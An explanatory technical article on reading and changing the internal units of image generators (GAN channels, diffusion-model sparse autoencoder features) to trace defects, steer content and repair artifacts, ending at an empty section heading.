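# Using the internal units of image generators to find faults, monitor generation and control the output

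## What are the internal units of an image generator, and how are they read and changed?

An image generator is a neural network that produces pictures, today usually from a written prompt. It has dozens of layers, and each layer passes a large array of numbers, called its activations, to the next. Most of these numbers mean nothing to a person looking at them, but a few correspond to something visible in the picture. One may rise wherever there is a tree, and another wherever a certain smudge appears. A unit is any internal part of a generator that researchers can read or change. Since 2018, researchers have used units to trace faults, watch an image as it forms, adjust what it shows and suppress unwanted content.

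Most of this work concerns two families of generator, generative adversarial networks and the diffusion models that followed them.

### Generative adversarial networks

A generative adversarial network (GAN) is a pair of networks that engineers train against each other. The generator $G$ turns a list of random numbers $z$ into a picture. The discriminator $D$ receives either a real photograph or a generated picture and outputs a number between 0 and 1, its estimate that the picture is real. Lai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Principles of Diffusion Models*, give the training objective as

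$$\min_{G}\max_{D}\;\mathbb{E}_{x}[\log D(x)]+\mathbb{E}_{z}[\log(1-D(G(z)))].$$

Training adjusts $D$ to raise this quantity and $G$ to lower it. $G$ can lower it only by producing pictures that $D$ scores as real. After training, the generator runs without $D$ and produces each picture in a single pass.

A convolutional generator first spreads the random vector over a small grid, with several hundred numbers at each position. Later layers combine the numbers of neighbouring positions and enlarge the grid, until the last layer writes three colour values per pixel. A channel, also called a feature map, is the set of values that one of those several hundred numbers takes across the whole grid. *GAN Dissection* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2018), the study that opened this line of work, treated each channel as a unit, with 512 in a typical layer. The layers that follow compute the picture only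 from these channels, so the channels must already hold all the information about what the picture will show. Before the study, nobody knew whether the information about trees, for example, was held in a small group of channels.

### Diffusion models

A diffusion model arrives at its picture gradually. For training, engineers mix a real picture $x_0$ with random noise $\varepsilon$,

$$x_i=\bar\alpha_i\,x_0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_i^2}\;\varepsilon,$$

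and train a network to estimate $\varepsilon$ from the mixture. At $\bar\alpha_i=0.6$, for instance, the mixture is 0.6 times the picture plus 0.8 times the noise. Many pictures could lie under the same noisy input, and the estimate with the smallest expected squared error is an average over all of them, as Lai and colleagues show. This is why an early guess at the finished picture looks like a blur.

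To generate an image, the sampler starts from pure noise, then repeatedly uses the network to estimate the noise and removes part of it. Each repetition is a denoising step. Older models often take about 50 steps, while FLUX.2-klein, the 9-billion-parameter model that *CRAFT* (2026) builds on, takes four.

Many recent models use a variant called flow matching. Baek, Lew and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Concept Omission in Multimodal Diffusion Transformers*, set it out: the noisy image $x_t$ lies on a straight line between the clean picture (at $t=0$) and noise (at $t=1$), and the network predicts the direction $v$ of that line. A step moves the image a little way back along it, and one long step gives a preview of the finished picture at any moment:

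$$x_{t-\Delta t}\approx x_t-\Delta t\cdot v,\qquad \hat x_0\approx x_t-t\cdot v.$$

Most current models do all this in a compressed "latent" version of the image, which a separate decoder turns into pixels at the end.

A unit in a diffusion model has a value for each position at every step, whereas a GAN channel has only one value per position. A full description of the diffusion unit is therefore a trajectory across steps. If a researcher changes the unit at one step, the change passes through every later step before it reaches the picture. Yeung, Poduval and colleagues (2026) note in *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models* that coarse structure settles early and detail settles late.

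### How the prompt gets in

A text encoder first turns the prompt into tokens, each a vector standing for a word or part of a word. Image positions then draw on those tokens through attention. Position $i$ computes a query vector $q_i$, token $j$ supplies a key $k_j$ and a value $v_j$, and the position receives a weighted sum of the values:

$$a_{ij}=\frac{\exp(q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt d)}{\sum_m \exp(q_i\cdot k_m/\sqrt d)},\qquad \text{out}_i=\sum_j a_{ij}v_j,$$

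where $d$ is the length of the query vector. The weights for one position add up to 1.

Stable Diffusion 1.5 and its larger successor, SDXL, use a U-Net, a network that shrinks the image grid and then enlarges it again. The prompt enters the U-Net through cross-attention, in which the queries come from the image and the keys and values come from the text. Information flows only from the text to the image, so the U-Net leaves the text encoder's vectors unchanged.

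A multimodal diffusion transformer (MM-DiT) drops that separation by joining text and image tokens into one sequence in which every token can attend to every other (joint attention). FLUX.1 is the most common example in this research. *DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) describes it as 19 double-stream blocks, in which the text and image streams have separate weights and interact only through attention, followed by 38 single-stream blocks that process both together. At 512 × 512 pixels, it has 1,024 image positions (a 32 × 32 grid) and 512 text positions. *Exploring Attention Sinks in Text-to-Image Transformers from Diffusion and Autoregressive Models* (2026) lists Z-Image, Qwen-Image and Hunyuan-Image as models of the same type.

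*Text Template Tokens Are Implicit Semantic Registers in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) divides the table of joint-attention weights into four blocks: text to text, text to image, image to text, and image to image. The image-to-text block has the same function as cross-attention in a U-Net. A U-Net has no equivalent of the text-to-image block, which makes the vector for "car" change according to whether a car is taking shape in the image. Text tokens in an MM-DiT can therefore carry information about the image, and Baek and colleagues make use of this.

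Most diffusion models also rely on classifier-free guidance to make the picture follow the prompt more closely. At each step the network runs twice from the same noisy image, once with the prompt $c$ and once with an empty one, and the sampler combines the two outputs $s$ with a weight $\omega$:

$$s_{\text{guided}}=\omega\,s(c)+(1-\omega)\,s(\varnothing).$$

At $\omega=0$ the prompt has no effect, and at $\omega=1$ the sampler uses the prompted output unchanged. Larger values exaggerate the difference between the runs with and without the prompt, which makes images match the prompt more closely but usually reduces their variety. A common setting for Stable Diffusion is 7.5.

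### Channels, neurons, attention maps and features

A channel in a GAN or a U-Net holds one value at each position of the image grid. In a transformer, the equivalent is one coordinate of each token's vector.

A neuron is one element of the hidden layer inside an MLP, the small fully connected network that follows attention in each transformer layer. In *One-Step is Enough*, Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2024) count 51,200 neurons in each of the blocks they study in SDXL Turbo, a fast version of SDXL.

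An attention map shows how much weight each image position places on one word of the prompt. The map for "bird", for example, may be brightest where the bird is forming. The weights are not directly comparable between architectures, because each image position's weights add up to 1 over the text alone in a U-Net, but over the text and the 1,024 image tokens together in an MM-DiT.

Channels and neurons are flawed units because a single one often responds to several unrelated things. This problem is called polysemanticity, and *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) gives it as the reason for turning to sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small extra network that researchers train on the activations of one layer while keeping the generator frozen. It learns a set of directions, called features, which together form the dictionary, and it rewrites each activation vector as a sum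 of a few features.

Features seem easier to name than neurons. In *Interpreting Large Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Dictionary Learning*, Shabalin, Kharlapenko and colleagues (2025) had a vision-language model explain each unit from the images that activate it most, then judge whether individual images fitted the explanation. SAE features from FLUX.1 scored higher than neurons overall, though a few neurons scored extremely well.

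### The sparse autoencoder, with a small example

Let $h$ be the activation vector at one image position. In the notation of Surkov and colleagues, the SAE computes

$$s=\sigma\big(W^{\text{enc}}(h-b_{\text{pre}})+b_{\text{act}}\big),\qquad h'=W^{\text{dec}}s+b_{\text{pre}}.$$

The first equation is the encoder. Each row of $W^{\text{enc}}$ produces a score for one feature, and $\sigma$ makes the result sparse. The common TopK version of $\sigma$ keeps the $k$ largest scores and sets the rest to zero. In the second equation, the decoder, each column of $W^{\text{dec}}$ is a feature's decoder direction, the vector that the feature contributes to the activation when it is on. Training reduces the squared difference between $h'$ and $h$. The largest SAEs in their main comparison have 5,120 features and keep 160 of them active at each position, and the training data for each block contained 384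 million vectors.

Suppose a layer had only two channels and the SAE had learned three features: "green" with decoder direction $f_1=(1,0)$, "upright edge" with $f_2=(0,1)$, and "tree" with $f_3=(0.6,0.8)$. Let the biases be zero, the encoder rows equal the decoder directions, and $k=1$.

Patch A has activation $(3,4)$. Its three scores are 3, 4 and $0.6\cdot3+0.8\cdot4=5$. Keeping only the largest gives $s=(0,0,5)$, which decodes to $5\cdot(0.6,0.8)=(3,4)$, an exact copy. Patch B has activation $(2,0.1)$. Its scores are 2, 0.1 and 1.28, so $s=(2,0,0)$ and the copy is $(2,0)$, with an error of 0.1 in the second channel.

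The tree feature is a direction across both channels, so both are strongly active on the tree patch, but neither represents "tree" by itself. Because there are three features and only two channels, at least one channel must take part in more than one feature, which is a small example of polysemanticity.

Shabalin and colleagues found that more than 99% of their dictionary features never became usefully active when they skipped normalising the activations, and that normalising them first brought this below 30%. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *D-Scope*, trained 150 SAEs on diffusion transformers and found that a dictionary can copy activations accurately while leaving many of its features unused. Accurate copying is therefore weak evidence that a dictionary contains a particular feature. A related tool, the transcoder, predicts a sublayer's output from its input.

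### Four operations

Reading a unit means recording its activity without changing it. The other three operations change the activity. Ablation sets it to zero. Insertion sets it to a fixed value, for which Bau and colleagues use the channel's average activity in places where the wanted object appears. Steering raises or lowers the activity, either by scaling it or by adding a direction to it.

The "tree" feature of the example shows how these differ. For an SAE feature, each operation amounts to adding or subtracting some multiple of $f_3$ from the layer's activation:

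| Operation on "tree" | Patch A, tree activity 5 | Patch B, tree activity 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Read | (3, 4) | (2, 0.1) |
| Ablate | (0, 0) | (2, 0.1) |
| Insert the value 5 | (3, 4) | (5, 4.1) |
| Scale by 2 | (6, 8) | (2, 0.1) |
| Add 2 × direction | (4.2, 5.6) | (3.2, 1.7) |

Scaling a tree feature cannot create a tree where the feature is inactive, because multiplying zero by any factor gives zero. Adding the feature's direction can introduce a tree there, at least in the layer's activations. In Mazur and colleagues' scheme, a factor between 0 and 1 weakens a feature, a factor above 1 amplifies it, and a negative factor reverses its contribution.

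A complete description of an intervention also has to give the layer, the denoising steps, the image positions and the steering strength. Strength has no common scale. Xu and colleagues change the activation $h_{t,p}$ at step $t$ and position $p$ by

$$h'_{t,p}=h_{t,p}+M_p\,\rho\,R(t)\,\hat u,$$

where $\hat u$ is the feature's direction at length 1, the mask $M_p$ is 1 inside the chosen region and 0 outside it, and $R(t)$ is the typical length of an activation vector at that step. A strength of $\rho=0.15$ is therefore a push of 15% of normal length. Baek and colleagues measure theirs in standard deviations along the direction and use 5.0 on FLUX.1. Nobody can tell from the two numbers which push is larger.

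Surkov and colleagues report that, under guidance, adding the same feature to both the prompted and the unprompted run makes the effects work against each other, so they add it to the prompted run and subtract it from the unprompted one. If adding the feature shifts a run's output by $\delta$, adding it to both runs moves the guided output by $\omega\delta+(1-\omega)\delta=\delta$, where $\omega$ is the guidance scale. With opposite signs, the guided output moves by $(2\omega-1)\delta$, which is $14\delta$ at the usual scale of 7.5. A real network is not linear, so the factor of 14 is only a guide.

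### Reading, changing, prompting and retraining

A readout uses internal activity to predict something about the image. The simplest kind is linear and compares a weighted sum of activations with a threshold. In *When Guidance Becomes a Guard*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) fit such a score to the difference between the prompted and unprompted runs to recognise unsafe requests. Their generator stays frozen, and a request that passes the check continues exactly as it would have without one. A readout can also be a language model. *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language* (2026) describes one that answers questions about details still blurred or invisible in the half-finished picture. It did consistently poorly when the researchers shuffled the activations between images, so its answers depended on each image's own activations and were not just guesses from the wording.

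A successful readout doesn't show that the generator uses the information found. A unit may be active when the image contains a tree, for example, without helping to produce the tree. Shabalin and colleagues found an anime-style feature that changed the output for the prompt "A cartoon" but not for "A person". This is less surprising given how an SAE feature works. Its encoder row determines when it turns on and its decoder direction determines what it adds, but later layers may not respond to the addition. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* also points out that steering shows what amplifying a feature does, but not what causes the feature to be active.

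Changing a unit alters the activations of one run and leaves the prompt and weights as they were. A new prompt changes the input, but the user can't be sure the network will react as intended. *DreamReader* (Prakash, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) cites the limits of prompt-based control as one reason for working on the internals. Retraining changes the weights, and so changes every later image. Ablating a channel in every run is similar to retraining, because an engineer could get the same result by setting the channel's outgoing weights to zero.

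### The measures that recur

- Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) compares the statistics of a set of generated images with those of a reference set; lower means closer.
- Image-text similarity is the agreement between an image and a phrase according to a model such as CLIP or SigLIP 2, which places both in one vector space; higher means a better match.
- LPIPS estimates how different two images look to a person, with 0 for identical images.
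- The true-positive rate is the share of bad cases that a detector catches, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags by mistake.

What a low FID means depends on the reference images. Bau and colleagues compare generated images with real photographs, so a low value means the images are realistic, while Prakash and colleagues compare steered images with unsteered ones, so a low value means that steering changed little.

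Similarity and LPIPS need to be read together when evaluating steering, because stronger steering tends to raise both. LPIPS does not distinguish wanted changes from off-target ones, so Xu and colleagues compute it outside the region they meant to alter. A detection rate likewise needs to be read with the false-positive rate, since a detector that flags everything catches every bad case. Li and colleagues compare detectors at a false-positive rate of 5%, which allows at most 15 false alarms on their 300 harmless test prompts.

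## How do researchers show that a unit causes something in the picture?

A channel can be active wherever there is a tree without helping to draw it, so researchers change the channel and check whether the trees change too. The standard procedure comes from *GAN Dissection*, in which Bau and colleagues matched channels to the objects that appeared where they were active, then forced channels off and on and measured the effect on the objects. They worked mainly with Progressive GANs, each of which generated one type of scene, such as churches, living rooms or conference rooms.

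### Matching channels to objects

Much of the study concerns the generator's fourth layer, where each of the 512 channels is an 8 × 8 grid of values. The finished image has 256 × 256 pixels. To compare the two, the researchers enlarge the channel's grid to the size of the image and mark every pixel where the value exceeds a threshold. A segmentation network, a separate model that labels each pixel of a picture with the object it shows, marks the tree pixels. The score is the intersection over union (IoU), the number of pixels in both masks divided by the number in at least one:

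$$\text{IoU}=\frac{|\text{active}\,\cap\,\text{tree}|}{|\text{active}\,\cup\,\text{tree}|}.$$

Suppose a channel is active on 100 pixels, trees cover 80, and 60 pixels are in both. The union is 100 + 80 − 60 = 120 pixels, so the score is 60/120 = 0.5. A channel that is active everywhere gets a low score because it makes the union large.

The score depends on the threshold. For each pair of channel and object, the researchers use a separate set of images to find the threshold at which the channel's mask gives the most information about the object's mask, measured as the mutual information of the two masks divided by their joint entropy.

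In practice, scores are well below 1. A channel that matches dining tables of many colours, shapes and viewpoints scores 0.34, and one that matches sofas scores 0.29. The threshold for counting a channel as a match is only 0.05, together with a pixel accuracy above 0.75. Scores are low partly because an 8 × 8 grid is too coarse to trace an outline and the segmentation network makes many mistakes. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) reports that the segmentation network's average IoU on objects is just 23.4%.

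The labels come from an imperfect network, so the researchers checked them against people's descriptions. For each of the 512 channels in one layer of a living-room generator, between five and nine people described the highlighted patches in the images that activated it most. For 201 channels, at least half of the people used the same word. The automatic method also gave a confident label to 154 of those 201. Its label matched the people's word in 104 cases and was usually slightly more or less specific in the rest (such as "ottoman" for "sofa"). A new group of people then rated the 154 automatic labels, and 149 received majority approval.

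In one failure, people labelled a channel "sofa" after seeing its top 20 images, while the method, which used 1,000 images, labelled it "ceiling". Sofas dominated the top 20 but ceilings dominated the full sample, so the most strongly activating images were misleading about what the channel usually responds to. In another, a channel was active on the white bars at the top and bottom of letterboxed images. People recognised it easily, but the segmentation network has no label for such bars.

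### Forcing channels off and on

A good match still doesn't show that the channel produces the object. In a kitchen generator, Bau and colleagues found a channel whose peak activity predicts with 78.2% accuracy whether the picture will contain a large window. But the generator often draws large windows when that channel is inactive, so other channels must be able to produce them.

The causal test uses ablation and insertion. The researchers generate an image from some random vector, then generate it again from the same vector with a set of channels $U$ forced to zero, and once more with $U$ forced to the insertion value $k$. The segmentation network measures how much of each picture the object covers. The average causal effect is the difference between the two altered versions, relative to the object's normal coverage:

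$$\delta_{U\to c}=\frac{\mathbb{E}[s_c(x_{\text{inserted}})]-\mathbb{E}[s_c(x_{\text{ablated}})]}{\mathbb{E}[s_c(x)]},$$

where $s_c(x)$ is the share of image $x$ that object $c$ covers. If trees normally cover 10% of the picture, 16% after insertion and 4% after ablation, the effect is (16 − 4)/10 = 1.2. Coverage of 22% after insertion and 10% after ablation would also give 1.2, although in that case switching the channels off removes no trees at all. It is therefore worth looking at removal and insertion separately.

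Objects usually depend on several channels, so the researchers need to find a good set. There are about $4\times10^{35}$ ways to choose 20 channels out of 512, far too many to try. Instead they give every channel a dial $\alpha_u$ between 0 and 1. At $\alpha_u=0.3$, ablation removes 30% of the channel's activity, and insertion moves the activity 30% of the way to $k$. Gradient descent then adjusts all 512 dials together to minimise

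$$-\delta_{\alpha\to c}+\lambda\lVert\alpha\rVert_2.$$

The first term rewards a large causal effect on the object. The second penalises turning the dials up, which pushes the search towards a small set of channels. Each dial starts in proportion to its channel's IoU from the matching stage. Since most positions in a church scene could never hold a door, the search concentrates on positions where the object is present or where turning on every channel would create it. The researchers then keep the 20 channels with the highest dials.

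### What the channels remove and insert

In conference rooms, ablating 20 channels removed most of the people, and ablating other sets of 20 removed most of the curtains and most of the windows. Tables and chairs became smaller and sparser but rarely disappeared. Windows were harder to remove from bedrooms, as hard as chairs were from conference rooms. In some scenes, the generator replaced windows with similar-looking objects such as paintings.

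Bau and colleagues suggest that an object is hard to remove when the generator has learned that the scene always contains it. For example, conference rooms almost always have chairs, and nearly every bedroom in the training photographs has a window. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it. A simpler possible explanation is that 20 channels are too few to remove some objects. They counted 31 channels matching tables or table parts in one layer of a dining-room generator, and 65 matching sofas in a layer of a living-room generator.

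Matching alone can also find channels with a causal effect. In the 2020 work, Bau and colleagues skipped the search and ablated the 20 channels with the highest tree IoU in a church generator. Over 10,000 images, this removed 53.3% of the tree pixels and left the buildings unchanged. Walls and windows appeared where the trees had been, which the researchers took as a sign that the generator had already computed what was behind them. Later layers might equally have filled the gap with a likely wall once the tree signal was gone, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

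In *On the Units of GANs*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2019) tested insertion by turning on the same 20 door channels, at the same level, at one grid position at a time in church scenes. A door often appeared on buildings, especially where there was already a window, and its size, material and orientation suited the wall. No door appeared in the sky or on trees. The researchers traced the change through the network and found that it affected the last layers more near buildings than near trees or sky. Later layers evidently suppress a door that doesn't fit, though the researchers could not say how.

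So these channels cause doors only where the rest of the scene allows one. Sparse features also need to be tested in several contexts. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) cites studies in which the effect of steering varied with the input and was sometimes the opposite of what was intended.

### Responding to a concept and producing it

An SAE feature has a separate encoder row and decoder direction, so it can also match a concept without causing it to appear. The clearest measurements of this come from language models. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) distinguishes input features, which mainly respond to what is in the text, from output features, which mainly influence what the model writes next.

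They start by multiplying a feature's decoder direction by the model's output weights, which gives a list of the 20 words the feature most directly promotes. The input score is the share of the feature's top-activating words that are on this list. For the output score, they give the model a neutral opening ("In my experience,"), push the feature hard, and record the change in

$$P=\Big(1-\frac{r}{|V|}\Big)\,p,$$

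where $p$ is the probability of the best-placed word on the list, $r$ is its rank among all possible next words and $|V|$ is the size of the vocabulary. A low input score doesn't mean that a feature responds to nothing. It means only that the words it responds to are not the words it promotes.

Few of the 6,800 features sampled from two sizes of Google's Gemma 2 had both a high input score and a high output score. Input scores were high in early layers, and output scores were high in late ones. One early feature responded to "primary" and had an input score of 0.82 and an output score near zero. Amplifying it moderately had no effect, and amplifying it strongly made the model repeat "school". Amplifying a late feature with an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81 made the model write coherent sentences about hair.

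Arad and colleagues report that discarding features with low output scores makes steering two to three times better. On the outside benchmark they use, most of that gain comes from something other than this filter. At one layer, published SAE steering scored 0.140, their own run without the filter scored 0.387, and their run with the filter scored 0.470. At the other layer, the filter raised the score from 0.293 to 0.546. The filter clearly helps, improving scores by a factor of about 1.2 to 1.9 in these two comparisons.

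The output score can't be used directly on an image generator, which has no vocabulary to compare a feature with, but the distinction seems to carry over. Mazur and colleagues used an attribution graph (a map of which features feed into which) to find text features in FLUX.1 that influence a baseball bat. Some of these features are active on the words "baseball bat". Others respond to related words such as "batter" and "glove" but not to "baseball bat" itself. When the researchers reversed the related features, the object kept its shape but stopped being a baseball bat in 87.5% of images, often becoming a plain wooden stick. Reversing the features active on "baseball bat" did this in only 27.1% of images, and more often replaced or removed the object. A search for features that respond to "baseball bat" would therefore have missed the ones that make the object a baseball bat rather than a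 stick.

### Picking features in a diffusion model

A dictionary can hold thousands of features, so researchers have to choose which ones to change. The simplest way is to look at the images that activate each feature most and name what they share. This requires no goal in advance, but it has the same weakness as the sofa channel, which gets worse when things always occur together. In *From Activation to Intervention*, Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026) studied image-recognition networks and found two features that were active on nearly the same regions of nearly the same pictures. One represented the presence of a pattern and the other its density. The researchers could see the difference only when they changed each feature and turned the result back into a picture.

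Researchers also tested how much it helps to see the effects of changing a feature. They asked a language model to predict which of two new images would activate a feature more strongly. For one network's features on bird photographs, the model was right 66.3% of the time after seeing top-activating images, and 68.2% when it also saw the effects of changing the feature. When it saw low-activation images instead of those effects, alongside the top-activating images, it was right 73.0% of the time. Low-activation images may therefore help someone name a feature more than images showing what the feature does.

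A second way is to contrast prompts and keep the features that are more active with the concept than without it. This can pick up too much. In a test on FLUX.1, Mazur and colleagues tried to stop the model from drawing objects in their usual red when the prompt asked for another colour, such as a white stop sign. They always suppressed one "red" feature and added three companions, varying only the rule for choosing them:

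| Companions | Requested colour | Object destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.2% | 0.0% |
| Most active on the prompt's words | 64.2% | 0.4% |
| Largest contrast with a neutral prompt | 23.3% | 75.8% |
| Most often active together with "red" | 76.7% | 21.7% |

Contrast did worst, presumably because a stop sign differs from a neutral prompt in much more than its colour.

Paired generations make the contrast tighter. Surkov and colleagues generate two images from the same noise with prompts that differ in one respect, such as "a cute little pig with big eyes" and the same sentence with "bunny". A segmentation network finds the animal in each, and they rank every feature by

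$$\gamma=\frac{s^{\text{pig}}}{\sum s^{\text{pig}}}-\frac{s^{\text{bunny}}}{\sum s^{\text{bunny}}},$$

where $s$ is the feature's average activity inside the animal's outline and each sum runs over all features. A feature that makes up 4% of the activity in the pig and 0.5% in the bunny scores 0.035. The shared noise and wording cancel most of what the pictures have in common. The cost is that the user must first generate a picture containing the desired change, which is one reason Xu and colleagues search their dictionaries with a text query instead.

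All these rules rank features by when they are active. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that selecting the highest-scoring features gave suboptimal steering across several methods and tasks. One problem is that a dictionary may split a concept across several features, some of which score too low to be selected.

Baker (2026), in *ESSI*, brings back the double test from GAN Dissection, checking whether the same features can both remove an object and insert it. The method segments the object in images from SDXL Turbo, ranks features by how much more active they are on the object, and keeps the smallest set that lets a linear classifier tell object from background almost as well as the full set does. Baker compares it with four other methods on 20 objects. Adaptive thresholding repeatedly retrains a classifier on fewer features, and optimal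 sparse probing treats feature selection as a mathematical optimisation problem. SAeUron, by Cywiński and Deja, searches for features by generating and scoring images. *CASL* (2026) trains an extra mapping that ties features to a named concept.

| Method | Removal, automatic strength | Insertion, automatic strength | Removal, searched strength | Insertion, searched strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
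| ESSI | 0.83 | 1.99 | 0.91 | 2.64 |
| Adaptive thresholding | 0.83 | 2.48 | 0.85 | 2.52 |
| Optimal sparse probing | 0.83 | 1.86 | 0.80 | 1.88 |
| SAeUron | 0.85 | 2.59 | 0.96 | 2.48 |
| CASL | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.51 |

The removal score is the average of the share of images that no longer show the removed object and the share of images of other objects that still show those objects. The insertion score is the change in a classifier's output for the wanted object, divided by the average change for the other 19 objects. When strengths are set automatically, the first three methods tie on removal but differ by a third on insertion, so success at removing an object is weak evidence that the same features can create it.

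The insertion score is a rough measure, though. It measures the size of a change, but not its direction or how often a recognisable object appeared. Baker also used only one random seed. CASL may have scored poorly because of the change of setting, since its developers tested it on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and on facial features. ESSI's main advantage is that it selects features with about 9,000 times less computation than SAeUron, but its best scores require a separate search for the strength, which reduces the advantage to about eightfold.

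*What Remains After Concept Erasure?* (2026) describes a stricter check that tests each candidate feature by itself. The researchers add the feature at several strengths while the model generates images from prompts that don't mention the concept. A feature passes only if an independent classifier finds that the images have shifted towards the concept, under a rule fixed before anyone scores an image. The researchers run the same check on random features of matched size, to show how much of a shift any addition of that size would produce. They tried this check on artistic styles, but picked the features for their main results by a ranking score.

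## Can visual defects be traced to units and repaired?

The ablation that removed trees from church scenes can also remove visual defects such as smears, distorted regions and broken texture, if particular units produce them. Errors in following the prompt are a separate problem.

### Artifact units in GANs

In 2018, Bau and colleagues looked for units linked to visual defects in the fourth layer of a Progressive GAN. They generated 1,000 images and, for each of the layer's 512 channels, viewed the ten images that activated it most. If those images had noticeable defects, they marked the channel as an "artifact unit". Finding 20 of these units typically took about ten minutes.

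They then set all 20 to zero. The FID between generated images and 50,000 real photographs fell from 43.16 to 27.14, while ablating 20 random channels left it at 43.17. Human raters, who gave 20,000 judgements in all, found the repaired image more realistic than the original 72.4% of the time, compared with 49.9% for the random ablation, which is about chance.

In a 2019 record of a talk on the same work, Bau and colleagues report that FID fell from 52.87 to 32.11, and they give a preference of 79.0%. FID fell by just under 40% in both accounts, but the exact values evidently depend on details of the set-up.

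Bau and colleagues chose the 10,000 generated images in the FID test for their high activity on the 20 artifact units, so defects were probably much more common in them than in the generator's usual output. Images with less activity on those units have less to gain from switching them off. The experiment therefore shows that the 20 units cause defects and that switching them off helps the affected images, but it doesn't measure the improvement for an ordinary batch. Bau and colleagues also write that the edited network beats state-of-the-art GANs, but a test on specially chosen images can't establish that.

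Selecting images for high activity on the artifact units also affects the random control. Zeroing a channel has a larger effect when the channel is very active, so ablating random units probably disturbed the images less than ablating the artifact units did. This difference doesn't account for the result, because a stronger random disturbance would be unlikely to make images more realistic.

An automatic version replaces the human viewers with FID. For each channel, the researchers generate 200,000 images, keep the 10,000 that activate it most, and compare those with the real photographs. Most channels score well, but a few score clearly worse. Of the 20 worst, 10 are also on the hand-picked list, compared with fewer than one expected by chance.

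A channel can also have a high FID when its images have no visible defects. FID rises when a sample is unrepresentative as well as when it is defective, and the images that strongly activate one channel are an unrepresentative sample. A channel that responded only to night scenes could score badly even if every night scene looked fine. In *Automatic Correction of Internal Units in Generative Neural Networks* (2021), Tousi, Jeong and colleagues found a channel in a church generator that had the fifth-highest FID of 512, although the images that activated it most looked natural.

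### Finding the defective region and turning units down

Tousi and colleagues labeled as defective 17% of the churches, 39% of the faces and 41% of the bedrooms generated by three Progressive GANs. The discriminator's output could not identify these images, because its scores for normal and defective ones overlapped heavily.

The researchers labelled 2,000 generated images by hand and trained a small classifier to separate defective, normal and real pictures. They then used GradCAM to highlight the regions that most influenced a "defective" classification, so nobody had to outline each defect by hand. The rest of the method follows the object matching described earlier, with "defect" in place of "tree". A channel's defective score is the average IoU between the areas where the channel is most active and the highlighted regions.

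Zeroing the 20 highest-scoring channels in one layer removed a shadow from a church but left a hole in another church's wall and a texture error in a third. The texture error persisted because many channels shared it and the top 20 didn't include them all. Ablating 15 hand-picked channels related to that error removed it.

Ablating more channels can reduce a defect but also damage the rest of the image. As the researchers increased the number of ablated channels, a stain in the corner of one picture shrank, but the trees and the church deteriorated. Many channels contribute to normal content as well as to defects, and setting them to zero removes both.

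Tousi and colleagues therefore turn channels down in proportion to their scores. In each of the first six layers they take the fifth of the channels with the highest defective scores and replace each activation $h$ with

$$h' = 0.9\,(1-\text{DS})\,h,$$

where DS is the defective score, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. A channel with a score of 0.2 keeps 72% of its activity, one with 0.8 keeps 18%, and only a score of 1 means complete ablation.

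They tested this on 1,000 defective images from each generator. The table gives the FID after each treatment, and its last row is for images that people had labelled normal.

| Treatment | Churches | Faces | Bedrooms |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.95 | 36.16 | 61.17 |
| Ablate random channels | 53.43 | 42.10 | 67.46 |
| Ablate channels with the worst FID | 40.66 | 44.37 | 48.48 |
| Ablate channels with the highest defective scores | 32.82 | 35.40 | 44.93 |
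| Turn channels down across six layers | 23.96 | 34.71 | 40.71 |
| Normal images, for comparison | 22.37 | 29.80 | 29.15 |

The gradual correction worked best in every case, though it closed 94% of the gap to normal images for churches and only 23% for faces. On faces, ablating the channels with the worst FID did more harm than ablating random ones. The comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of gentler scaling, because the gradual correction also acts on more layers and channels than the other methods.

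Human ratings were less favourable than the FID scores. After correction, raters judged 54.5% of the churches, 53.0% of the faces and 46.8% of the bedrooms to be normal, so about half were still defective. They saw an improvement in 86% to 96% of cases. For churches, FID was nearly back to normal, but 45% of the images still had a visible fault.

Some improvements came from simplifying the picture. The correction removed glasses and sunglasses from faces when the defect was in the background, perhaps because the classifier had learned to associate glasses with defects. It also changed the structure of a church and the angle of a face. A local version reduces these unintended changes by turning channels down only inside the region that GradCAM highlights.

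The method worked less well on newer GANs. In StyleGAN2 and in U-net GAN, a variant of the BigGAN design, the researchers had to score the units separately for each image instead of using one fixed list. FID fell from 117.91 to 113.08 in StyleGAN2 and from 145.15 to 143.85 in U-net GAN. With only 100 images per model, these changes may be noise.

### When ablation is a sound repair

Ablating channels is a sound way to repair a defect when those channels are active almost only where the defect is and include nearly all the channels that produce it. Ablating channels that also carry normal content usually causes visible damage, so this mistake is easier to notice than missing some of the channels that produce the defect.

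Suppose 15 channels produce a texture error and an engineer ablates the eight most active. The error becomes rarer or fainter and the average score improves, but the other seven channels still produce it whenever the random input activates them. A test on images chosen for high activity in the eight ablated channels would miss this, because few of those images would contain errors from the other seven.

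The test Bau and colleagues used has this blind spot. Ten of the 20 channels with the worst FID were not on their hand-picked list. Some were probably false alarms like those for night scenes, but others may have been faulty channels that stayed active after the repair.

A better test would be to have people count each type of defect in a random sample of images before and after the correction, and check that the object next to the defect is still there. Tousi and colleagues come closer to this because they chose images by their visible defects rather than by the activity of the units. But their FID scores and human ratings cover only defective images. For normal images, they show examples that the correction did not damage, which is weak evidence because the correction applies to every image the generator produces.

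### Detecting abrupt changes in diffusion models

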